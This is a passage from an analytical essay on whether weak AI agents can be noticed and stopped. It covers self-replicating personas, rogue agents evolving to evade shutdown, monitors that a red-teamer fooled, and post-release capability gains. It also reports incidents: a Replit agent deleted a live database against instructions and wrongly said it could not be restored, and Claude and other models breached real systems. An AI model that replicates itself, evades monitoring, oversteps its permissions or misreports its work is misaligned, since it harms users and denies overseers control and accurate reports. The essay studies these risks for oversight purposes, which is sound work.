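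The best real example of something spreading from a fairly weak model is GPT-4o's "awakened" persona, a character that claimed to be more than a program, although people did the copying. In 2025 some users found that the model would take on this persona. They posted prompts that brought out similar characters in other people's chats, and some users became deeply attached to these characters. *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) reports that OpenAI suppressed the personas by training its models not to support them, then sending suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat service despite protests.

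This success depended on OpenAI controlling both the weights and the hardware, being willing to train against the personas, and having no competitor that hosted them. If GPT-4o's weights had been public, users who wanted their companions back could have kept running them. People might also protect other agents or help them spread, because the agents persuaded or paid them or because they liked the idea. According to eggsyntax, at least one entrepreneur wants to release self-replicating agents deliberately.

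The experiment tested whether a persona could move to new weights. Researchers first trained a copy of GPT-4o to favour an awakened persona. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading models of 2025, ask the persona what a successor should preserve and turn its answers into 50 training conversations. A fresh copy of GPT-4o trained on these conversations also favoured the persona, even with no prompt telling it to. To measure this, the researchers had the model rate seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2, then subtracted the average of the other six ratings from the persona's. Training raised this score from −1.08 to +1.38 in GPT-4o, but the same training raised it only from +0.25 to +0.42 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

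In a second test, the original persona read pairs of answers and had to pick its own. It was right in 29 of 50 pairs when the other answer came from its GPT-4o successor, which is close to guessing. This is weak evidence that the successor was a faithful copy, because the persona did even worse against ordinary GPT-4o given the same written prompt, mistaking that model's answer for its own in 39 of 50 pairs. The persona was therefore a poor judge, and much of the resemblance may have come from the prompt alone.

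The experiment suggests that a weak agent can get past some of its limits by using a stronger one, since GPT-4o could not have arranged the training by itself. It is weaker evidence that such agents can operate independently, because the researchers provided the stronger model and the means to train, and the copies did not have to evade anyone or earn money to keep running.

### Identity checks and running costs

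An agent acting on its own has to open accounts, and many services try to block automated users. If checks blocked 95 per cent of its attempts to rent a server, it would need twenty attempts on average to get one, and the nineteen failures would give the companies a pattern to look for. RepliBench supports this objection, since identity checks were among the tasks that were hardest for models. But some services offer free hosting with few checks, and an owner may have left the agent logged in to an account that has already been verified.

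Money is another obstacle. Running a small hosted model nonstop costs about $2 to $8 a day at the prices given earlier. A person can easily afford that, but an agent has to earn it every day with skills that anyone can buy at the same price. Better-funded people with better models would compete for the same work and drive down what it pays. According to eggsyntax, many attempts to build agents that pay for themselves fail, though some succeed.

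An agent with stolen resources avoids much of this. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* described a criminal agent designed to run on other people's models, so that the victims pay for the computing and the criminals avoid bans by model providers. People built and launched this agent, so it is not a case of rogue replication, but it shows that running costs and provider bans are not dependable barriers.

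These obstacles probably explain why no population of self-sustaining agents is known to exist. They make any one agent unlikely to replicate successfully. But with millions of agents in use, the chance that all of them fail is much smaller than the chance that a particular one does.

### Selection without a plan

Natural selection could make agents that copy themselves better at spreading, even if none of them intends it. It requires only that the agents differ, that copies inherit the differences, and that some differences help an agent leave more copies.

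Agents that consist of text files easily meet the first two conditions, because an agent can change by adding a line to its instructions or notes, and its copies inherit that line. Files from different agents can also be combined. The third condition is met because an agent whose notes name a hosting provider that does little checking of its customers will tend to leave more copies than one without that note.

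Suppose 1,000 agents are running and each lasts a week. Of these, 990 leave an average of 0.8 successors each before someone shuts them down, so their numbers are falling. The other ten are, by chance, harder to notice, and they leave an average of 1.5 successors each.

| Week | Ordinary agents | Harder to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 507 | 34 | 541 |
| 6 | 260 | 114 | 373 |
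| 10 | 106 | 577 | 683 |

By week six, the shutdowns have removed the agents that are easy to find but left the others to multiply. Anyone counting the agents then would think the shutdowns were working. By week ten, 84 per cent of the agents are hard to notice, although none has become more intelligent or tried to hide.

In Anthropic's October study, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights passed notes from one generation to the next, and its success rate at setting itself up rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent, Centrum.cz reports. This small example of inheritance involved learning from written notes more than selection, but it shows that a line of weak agents can improve at a task while the model's weights stay the same.

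Agents that replicate are less certain to evolve than *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* suggests. The paper describes an almost automatic process in which agents that earn more than they spend can survive, those that survive can replicate, and those that replicate will evolve. But most changes to an agent's files will probably do nothing or make it worse, and a population that shrinks fast enough dies out before a useful change turns up. If all 1,000 agents in the example left 0.8 successors on average, fewer than one would remain after 31 weeks. Selection also can't give an agent abilities that its model lacks, unless the agent moves to a better model. A population that relies on one provider or one host can disappear in a day, however well adapted it is.

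Selection is therefore a reason to act early. While the agents are few and similar, a single measure may remove them all. Later survivors will be the ones that earlier measures missed, and they may use several hosts and models.

### What botnets suggest

Computer viruses and worms are the closest precedent for software that people can't get rid of. Conficker, a worm released in 2008, was still turning up on computers more than ten years later, long after its makers seemed to have abandoned it. It could persist without any judgement because some owners didn't update their computers.

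Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely, shows how hard removal can be even when governments cooperate. In 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but *Personality Self-Replicators* recounts that it was spreading again within a year. Emotet's operators could rebuild it, so it was never outside human control. With rogue agents, police would have nobody to arrest, and the agents wouldn't need anyone to rebuild them if they could restart from any surviving copy. However, weak agents might be less competent than Emotet's operators, and a clumsy recovery would be easier to spot.

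A virus uses its victim's computer for free and needs almost no computing power, whereas an agent needs a language model at every step. If the agent uses a hosted model, it leaves a trail of requests and somebody gets a bill. If it runs its own model, that model has to fit on whatever hardware the agent can reach. Anthropic's researchers estimated what a model could gain from a network of household devices as large as Kimwolf, a recent botnet. The network could hold about 133,000 copies, but their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 Nvidia H100 chips, which is tiny for a data centre. However, the network would be spread over homes in many countries, with no single owner who could turn it off.

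Weak replicating agents would most likely do the kinds of damage that viruses and spam already do. In their essay, eggsyntax lists fraud, floods of manipulative messages and using other people's computing power, and doubts that such agents would cause a true catastrophe. The agents would probably also stay below California's threshold, since their harm would consist of many small incidents. But a weak agent can do more damage if it has inherited access to something important, such as the passwords of the company that first deployed it. A copy that nobody controls may keep that access until someone changes the passwords.

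The essay recommends that hosting companies, model providers and financial services decide in advance how they would recognise such agents and cut them off. These companies would also have to distinguish rogue agents from the many legitimate ones that run on the same servers, call the same models and have a responsible owner. A block broad enough to catch every rogue copy could interrupt thousands of ordinary assistants, and the companies that sell them would have a reason to resist it.

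## Can people notice and stop weak agents in time?

People can prevent an agent from doing serious harm only if they notice the problem, respond quickly enough and have a way to switch the agent off. All three might be easier with a weak agent, but a weak agent can still act fast.

### How much happens before a halt

Suppose an operator runs c copies of an agent, and each copy takes r actions a second. People need a time D to detect that something is wrong and a further time R to respond and stop every copy. By then the copies have taken N actions, where

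N = c × r × (D + R)

A thousand copies that each act every ten seconds take 100 actions a second in total, so a one-hour delay allows 360,000 actions. The table shows other delays for the same number of copies. The two longest match delays in real incidents from 2026, which this section describes later.

| Time to detect and respond | Actions before the halt |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 |
| 1 hour | 360,000 |
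| 3 days | 26 million |
| 54 days | 467 million |

The formula doesn't include the agent's skill, but weakness can still matter because people may notice clumsy mistakes sooner and each action may do less damage. To reach California's threshold of $1 billion within the hour, the 360,000 actions would have to cause an average of about $2,800 of damage each. An assistant that pays invoices might come close to that average, but one that reads messages and moves appointments won't.

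The formula assumes that all the copies stop together and that the harm stops when they do. But some copies may keep running on a forgotten server, and stopping the agents does not reverse a payment already sent to the wrong account.

### Two market failures

Financial markets offer the best-documented cases of simple software acting faster than its operators could respond. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, part of the official account by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the regulator of futures markets.

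*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account of the crash. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume rose to nearly eight times its earlier level, so the program had to sell faster to keep that share. The futures fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes.

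At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. But the pause didn't cover individual shares, and some kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices had recovered by 3:08. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, puts the cost of the crash at about $1 trillion, but most of that must be market value that returned within the hour.

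Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 and never got it back. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the loss happened because a technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once activated it. An earlier change had disabled the old program's check for whether an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

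From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw large positions building up but couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Their monitoring tool lagged, gave no alerts and didn't show the firm's limits. In one attempted fix, Knight removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old program on those as well. The SEC doesn't describe how Knight finally stopped the orders, but it found that the firm had no procedure for halting the system automatically and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

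Knight's detection time was short, but its response time was ruinously long. It lost about $10 million a minute while its staff tried to work out the cause. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have saved around $400 million. The futures exchange did better because it had decided in advance when trading should stop, so it could stop trading before anyone understood the crash.

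Neither program had any general competence. AI agents are slower than trading software, but an operator can compensate by running many copies. Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second, which 15,000 copies could match if each acted every ten seconds. At the prices worked out earlier, that many copies of a small model would cost roughly $1,200 to $5,100 an hour. But most agents won't have a stockbroker's access to the market, and banks can limit how many payments an account makes. Such limits help as much as faster responses, because halving the rate of action has the same effect in the formula as halving the delay.

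### When one action is enough

A fast response doesn't help if the first harmful action does all the damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the programming company Replit. By his account, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

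The agent ran on commercial language models of the time, which were probably more capable than those a lenient rule would permit. It was still below expert level at this job, since a competent database administrator would have obeyed the instruction and known how to restore the data. There was only one agent, and its user was paying attention. The damage was limited because the deletion could be undone. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones, so that an agent working on an unfinished application couldn't affect real records.

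Weakness made this accident more likely. For errors of this kind, backups and restricted access protect people better than an off switch.

### Delays of weeks and months

Several incidents in 2026 show how long agents can misbehave before anyone notices. All of them involved frontier agents far more capable than a lenient rule would allow.

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, which OpenAI had set to research medical spending, lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on government documents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, the company emailed a government address meant for security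 tips from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon and took the portal offline on 15 September.

OpenAI said the delay between discovery and notification was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. The harm seems to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

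Anthropic discovered its own breaches only after OpenAI had disclosed the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The earliest incident was in April. The models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (Fortune, 2026). Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion themselves, according to the news site The State of AI.

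The third case comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing seven models on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the figures don't show how often released products would behave this way.

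| Incident | From action to discovery | After discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | 29 days until OpenAI told the government, then 5 until the portal went offline |
| Anthropic's tests | About three months for the earliest breach | 3 days until Anthropic told the organisations |
| AISI's tests | Up to 3 days | About an hour until AISI contained the agents |

Most of the delay came before discovery, and it had little to do with clever hiding. Anthropic found all three of its breaches within about a day of starting to look. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test, and noticed only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Such delays could easily occur with weak agents too, because the delay depends on whether anyone is watching. A small company that buys an office assistant probably won't have a security team or regularly read its logs.

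The intrusions are weaker evidence about permitted agents, because those agents would probably have failed at most of them. The other five models in AISI's tests took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs. This is mildly encouraging, but a model that misbehaved in one run in twenty would still have about a 10 per cent chance of a clean record over 44 runs. Some of the five may also have been frontier models.

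### What agents could hide from a determined investigator

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the same question inside the companies that build the most capable agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's researchers access to their best internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. The researchers asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without people's knowledge or permission. They considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

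METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some of the reasons. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much worse at stealth and at anticipating an opponent. When tasks were hard, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

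This is the best evidence for the argument that people can overpower weak agents. If frontier agents in early 2026 could not withstand a determined effort to shut them down, a GPT-4-level agent in the same company surely couldn't. But the finding applies only once somebody is investigating, and only to agents running on the company's own machines, not to agents that have copied themselves elsewhere. METR also expects rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months as models improve, but that matters for weak agents only if they become more capable.

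METR's independence had limits. Companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. METR still stands by its conclusions.

### Defenders with better AI

People can use a monitoring model to read an agent's actions as fast as the agent takes them and block suspicious ones before they happen. Defenders also have the logs and control the accounts. They can test their monitors in private and run as many copies as they can afford.

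A lenient rule for weak agents would strengthen this advantage. Under Aguirre's tiers, a model that is general and highly intelligent but not autonomous faces the same requirements as a weak agent, so companies could use a model like o3 to supervise one like GPT-4. Frontier agents may have no stronger model to supervise them.

Monitors have worked fairly well so far. According to METR, those at the leading AI companies caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although their quality varied. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so a monitor could read their reasoning. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But a real agent would have had to plan where the monitors could see it, and if the monitors had also been reading the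 researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thinks that such an attack would be very hard for current models.

False alarms are a more ordinary problem. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, the thousand copies in the earlier example would set off 360 false alarms an hour. If each takes a person five minutes to check, the company needs 30 people on duty at all times, which would defeat the purpose of using agents. A second, stronger model could dismiss 95 per cent of the false alarms, leaving 18 an hour, which two people could handle. It would also dismiss some real alarms, especially if it shared the first monitor's blind spots.

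The larger problem is that the people at risk may not have the monitors. The Medicare portal was an old system the government already wanted to replace, and its operators learned of the breach from an email. A fraudster's weak agents would look for victims with the poorest defences. SIPRI adds that companies' safeguards mostly concern their own agents, while the effects of interactions among many agents from different companies may be much harder to contain. In the flash crash, the futures exchange's safeguard worked as designed, but the trouble continued in markets it didn't cover.

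Better AI gives defenders an advantage wherever they use it and have the authority to act on what it finds. It does little to help a business or household that has only the agent.

### When an agent is too costly to lose

Someone who can switch an agent off may still decide not to. Stopping it while people investigate an alarm makes financial sense only if the cost of stopping is less than the probability that the alarm is genuine multiplied by the harm the agent would do if it is.

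Suppose a delivery company's agents plan its routes, and a fault would cost $5 million. If stopping the agents costs $500,000 because clerks have to do the planning for a day, the company should stop them when the chance of a fault exceeds 10 per cent. A year later, the clerks have left and a stoppage costs $2 million, so the company should wait until the chance exceeds 40 per cent, even though the agents are as easy to switch off as before. If the fault would mostly harm other people, the company may wait longer still.

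People hesitate like this even when little is at stake. Australian officials discussed the consequences of taking the Medicare statistics portal offline before they agreed to do it, although it was only a website for researchers.

People can also become attached to a system, as some users did to GPT-4o, and this can make even a fairly weak model hard to withdraw. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from its chat service in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days after many of them complained. The case is an imperfect precedent for stopping agents, because most people used GPT-4o as a chatbot and OpenAI removed it for commercial reasons, not in an emergency.

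Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (January 2025) describe a much larger version of the problem in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers, who can refuse to work, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests. A company or country that limits its use of AI falls behind its competitors, so each has a reason to keep replacing people even if everyone dislikes the result. The changes also reinforce one another, for example when companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence the laws that govern it. People could permanently lose control without any AI system rebelling or any single step looking like a disaster.

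One reply is that people would see this coming and could respond. They would still have votes and property, and they could ask AI advisers which policies would protect their interests. If those systems do what their owners want, it is unclear why the owners would let themselves lose influence. This argument is fairly strong, particularly because the process would take years. But it doesn't fully address competition, because a company may understand that it is becoming dependent and still be unable to afford to stop while its rivals continue.

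The scenario depends on AI that can replace people in nearly every important role, which weak agents can't do. While agents remain below expert level, companies still need experts, and some of them could take over in an emergency. That makes dependence on weak agents easier to reverse, though perhaps not quickly. A bank with 10,000 agents answering customers might keep its 50 best specialists, who could handle any case better than an agent but couldn't answer all the calls. And if agents do the junior work, fewer people will get the practice that makes them experts.

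Operators can measure how much they depend on the agents by switching them off on a quiet day and letting staff do the work. If a company finds this test too expensive to try, it would also find it hard to switch the agents off in an emergency.

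## Does a deployed agent stay at the level at which it was assessed?

An assessor tests an agent with particular tools and a particular computing budget. Afterwards, the agent's customers can change the tools and the budget, and its developer can change the model. If these changes make the agent much more capable, the last premise of the overpowering argument no longer holds, because the agent in use is stronger than the one people permitted.

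A released model can become more capable without full retraining, through tools, scaffolds, extra computation or fine-tuning (a short round of further training). Such gains are called post-deployment enhancements. Replacing the model altogether is a bigger change, but the customer may still see the same assistant under the same name.

| What changes | Who can change it | Typical cost | Would the original assessor know? |
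|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and tools | Developer, operator, customer, sometimes the agent | Often nothing, since many are free to download | Only if someone reports it |
| Computation per task | Anyone who pays for the computing | Up to about 200 times as much per answer | No, though a model's host can see heavy use |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights, or customers of a firm that offers it | Usually under 1 per cent of the original training computation | Not if the weights are public |
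| Memory and stored skills | The agent, as it works | Some storage and longer inputs | No, and each copy may learn different things |
| The model | Developer or operator | Often a change of settings, plus the new model's price | New models are usually announced, but a customer's switch is not |

### Measuring a gain in training computation

It is hard to compare a better score in mathematics with a better score in web research. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted both into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers train a model with C operations, and an enhancement then raises its score on some test. If they would have needed C′ operations to train a model that reached the higher score without the enhancement, then

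compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much on that test as five times the training computation would have.

In one example from Davidson and colleagues, researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 6 billion and 175 billion weights, on mathematical word problems. The small model wrote 100 solutions to each of 7,500 practice problems, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of it, called a verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. In the test, the small model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest. The small model with a verifier beat the large model without one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the large model took 26 times as much computation to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

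Training the verifier took little computation. A solution averaged about 200 tokens, so the training covered 7,500 × 100 × 200 = 150 million tokens, or 0.05 per cent of the 300 billion used to train GPT-3. Writing 100 solutions and rating them with the verifier takes about 200 times as much computation as writing one solution, but at the late-2026 prices of a small model it still costs only about a cent per problem.

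Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) rounds the finding to a fivefold gain for less than 1 per cent of the original computation. An enhancement with a fivefold gain would make GPT-4 do as well on the task in question as a model at the limit of Aguirre's safe harbour for low computation, but it would add almost nothing to the computation that a regulator counts.

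These figures call for some caution because they come from other researchers' published results, and people who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well. A gain can also be large because extra training would hardly have helped on that test. Most gains are also narrow. A model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system gained more than 20-fold in factual knowledge and mathematics, but did not get significantly better at translation. Asking models to reason step by step gave a gain of about 9-fold on some tests, but Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with newer models.

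Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain from several enhancements is usually much lower than the product of their separate gains. If three enhancements were each worth a fivefold increase in training computation and their effects were independent, together they would be worth a 125-fold increase. When researchers applied six techniques in turn to a small programming model, its success rate rose from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent, and two of the techniques accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

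### One model, two scores

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, designed to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar situations. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for OpenAI's leading model in two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own system, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

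| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published both sets of scores on the same day, for the same model. The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent therefore measures the effect of the software around the model, not how fast models improve. The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

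Measuring growth over time requires a fixed harness. In the Standard harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the news site's own, compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with the 99.9 per cent Astra scored in a different harness, which mixes the effects of a new model and a new harness.

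Sol had been held back in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record grew too long, Sol could no longer see its earliest moves either. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Any customer building on OpenAI's service can turn on the same two settings.

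In both cases, the first test had understated what the model could already do, and the model had learned nothing new. But an agent that does much better for its customers than for the assessor causes a regulator the same problem whether the ability is new or the test missed it.

Scaffolds don't always help this much. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a prize-winning entry whose best run had all its extra machinery switched off. By contrast, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that an open-source scaffold brought Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 99.95 per cent, compared with an official score of 30.16. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

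### More computation per task

The easiest way to get more out of an agent is to let it work longer, and a customer only has to raise a spending limit to do so. As a rule of thumb, the essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) counts each tenfold increase in computation during use as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training computation. Ten times as much computation per task would then be worth about five times as much training, and a hundred times as much would be worth about 25 times. The essay warns against relying on such formulas because the benefit depends on the task.

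McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute have since measured how much it varies. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), they gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than tests usually allow. The models could also submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run counted as solved if any answer was right.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
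|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Command-line computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Repairing software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two kinds of computer task are unsurprising, because the usual budgets for those tasks were already large. The medical result is more informative, because the scores hardly moved even though the budget rose 625-fold, which by the rule of thumb would be worth about 90 times the training computation. The models rarely used the whole budget, because they soon began repeating the same answers. The mathematics result is less certain than it looks, because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

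All six models were among the leading models of their time, so their results provide little direct evidence about an agent at GPT-4's level. But the older models in the study leveled off sooner in mathematics. On the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested there, stopped improving at a low level, much as GPT-4o had. A weak agent that gets stuck on a long task probably won't finish it just because someone pays for it to run longer.

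Weaker models may do better with many short attempts than with one long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total budget. The long run answered 41.7 per cent of the expert-level questions correctly. When the budget was split, at least one of the ten runs was correct on 60.6 per cent of them. The newest models tended to gain least, which fits what Brown and colleagues found with much weaker models. Someone still has to recognise which of the ten answers is right.

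### Fine-tuning by other people

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. *Thomson* (2026) describes further training of Qwen3.5-397B, a large model whose weights Alibaba has published. With one attempt at each question, the original model averaged about 65 per cent on four groups of tests, and the retrained model averaged 71.9 per cent. The original averaged 71.2 per cent when it combined four attempts, so one round of training raised the average slightly more than quadrupling the computation on every question. A model of this size is probably too capable to count as weak, but the same method works on smaller ones.

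Weak models can also be improved by training them on the outputs of stronger ones. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a model with 13 billion weights that Microsoft researchers fine-tuned on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. The fine-tuning took about 2.5 per cent as much computation as the model's original training and gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. The method can't improve the best models, since there are no better models to train them on. But under a lenient rule, many stronger models would be available for training permitted agents, because Aguirre's tiers also allow highly intelligent models that are not autonomous. An agent trained this way may still be less general than the stronger model, because it improves mainly at the tasks covered by its training examples.

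When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the hosting company has the training data and runs the resulting model, so it could tell the assessor about the change. If the weights are published, the fine-tuning can happen on machines no regulator knows about.

### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

An agent that can write software can also improve the software it runs in. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this, the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the system tests each change instead.

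The system started with one programming agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, it picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examined the records of its own attempts at test problems, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the modified agent on a small set of problems, tested it on more if it did well, and kept it if it could still edit code. Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped, because some later breakthroughs came from descendants of agents that had scored worse than their parents.

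After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a test of repairing real software had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. The agent had more precise editing tools, made several attempts at each problem and used a model to choose between them. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, and the weights did not change in either run.

This is unusually good evidence about weak agents. The software-repair run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is near the top of what a lenient rule would permit. Someone without access to the model's weights more than doubled the agent's performance. An assessor who had tested the first version would have had no reason to hear about the change.

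The result has several limits. One run on the software repairs required about two weeks and significant model fees. Even the best agent failed half the repairs and fell short of the leading commercial agents. Some of the measured improvement also came from picking agents that happened to do well on the problems used for selection. On the 50 Polyglot problems used during the run, the best agent scored 38.0 per cent, 24 points more than the first agent, but on the full test its lead was only 16.5 points. The skills also transferred unevenly. The agent developed on software repairs doubled the original Polyglot score, to 28.9 per cent, whereas the one developed on Polyglot raised the repair score only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent.

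Later evidence is mixed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that scaffolds from a similar system improved performance on other programming tests and with other models. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that the original system has a limited ability to improve itself outside programming, because people designed its procedure for proposing changes around programming tests. The successor it describes can rewrite that procedure too. A better editing tool can help an agent repair software without adding to the model's knowledge of science. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) points to a negative result from another self-improving programming agent, whose scaffold gave no gain over the bare model on competition mathematics and the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

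### Tools, notes and skills added during use

Much of the change after release comes from ordinary customers connecting their agents to more services. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied 177,436 public tools for agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that make changes, such as editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of total use. Much of this growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

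Other people can give an agent new abilities well before the model's developer does. An unofficial tool that connected agents to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one in its own product and eight months before OpenAI did. Agents also help to build tools, and the share of new tool packages written with AI assistance rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. A shortage of human programmers is therefore unlikely to limit the number of tools an agent can use.

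A regulator can partly follow this from outside. Stein describes a trial with British financial authorities that tracked tools for making payments. But this kind of monitoring counts downloads of public tools, so it misses tools that a company builds for itself and can't show which agents, if any, use a tool.

An agent can also change on its own. Voyager, a 2023 agent that ran on GPT-4, played Minecraft by writing small programs for actions such as making a tool. It saved the programs that worked and combined them for harder tasks. It collected more kinds of items than earlier agents did in the same number of moves. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later agent called Live-SWE-Agent builds and revises its own tools while repairing software. The small Qwen model in Anthropic's household-device study also improved by passing on notes. Aguirre wrote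 in March 2025 that AI lagged in continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, but that existing systems already had some of it.

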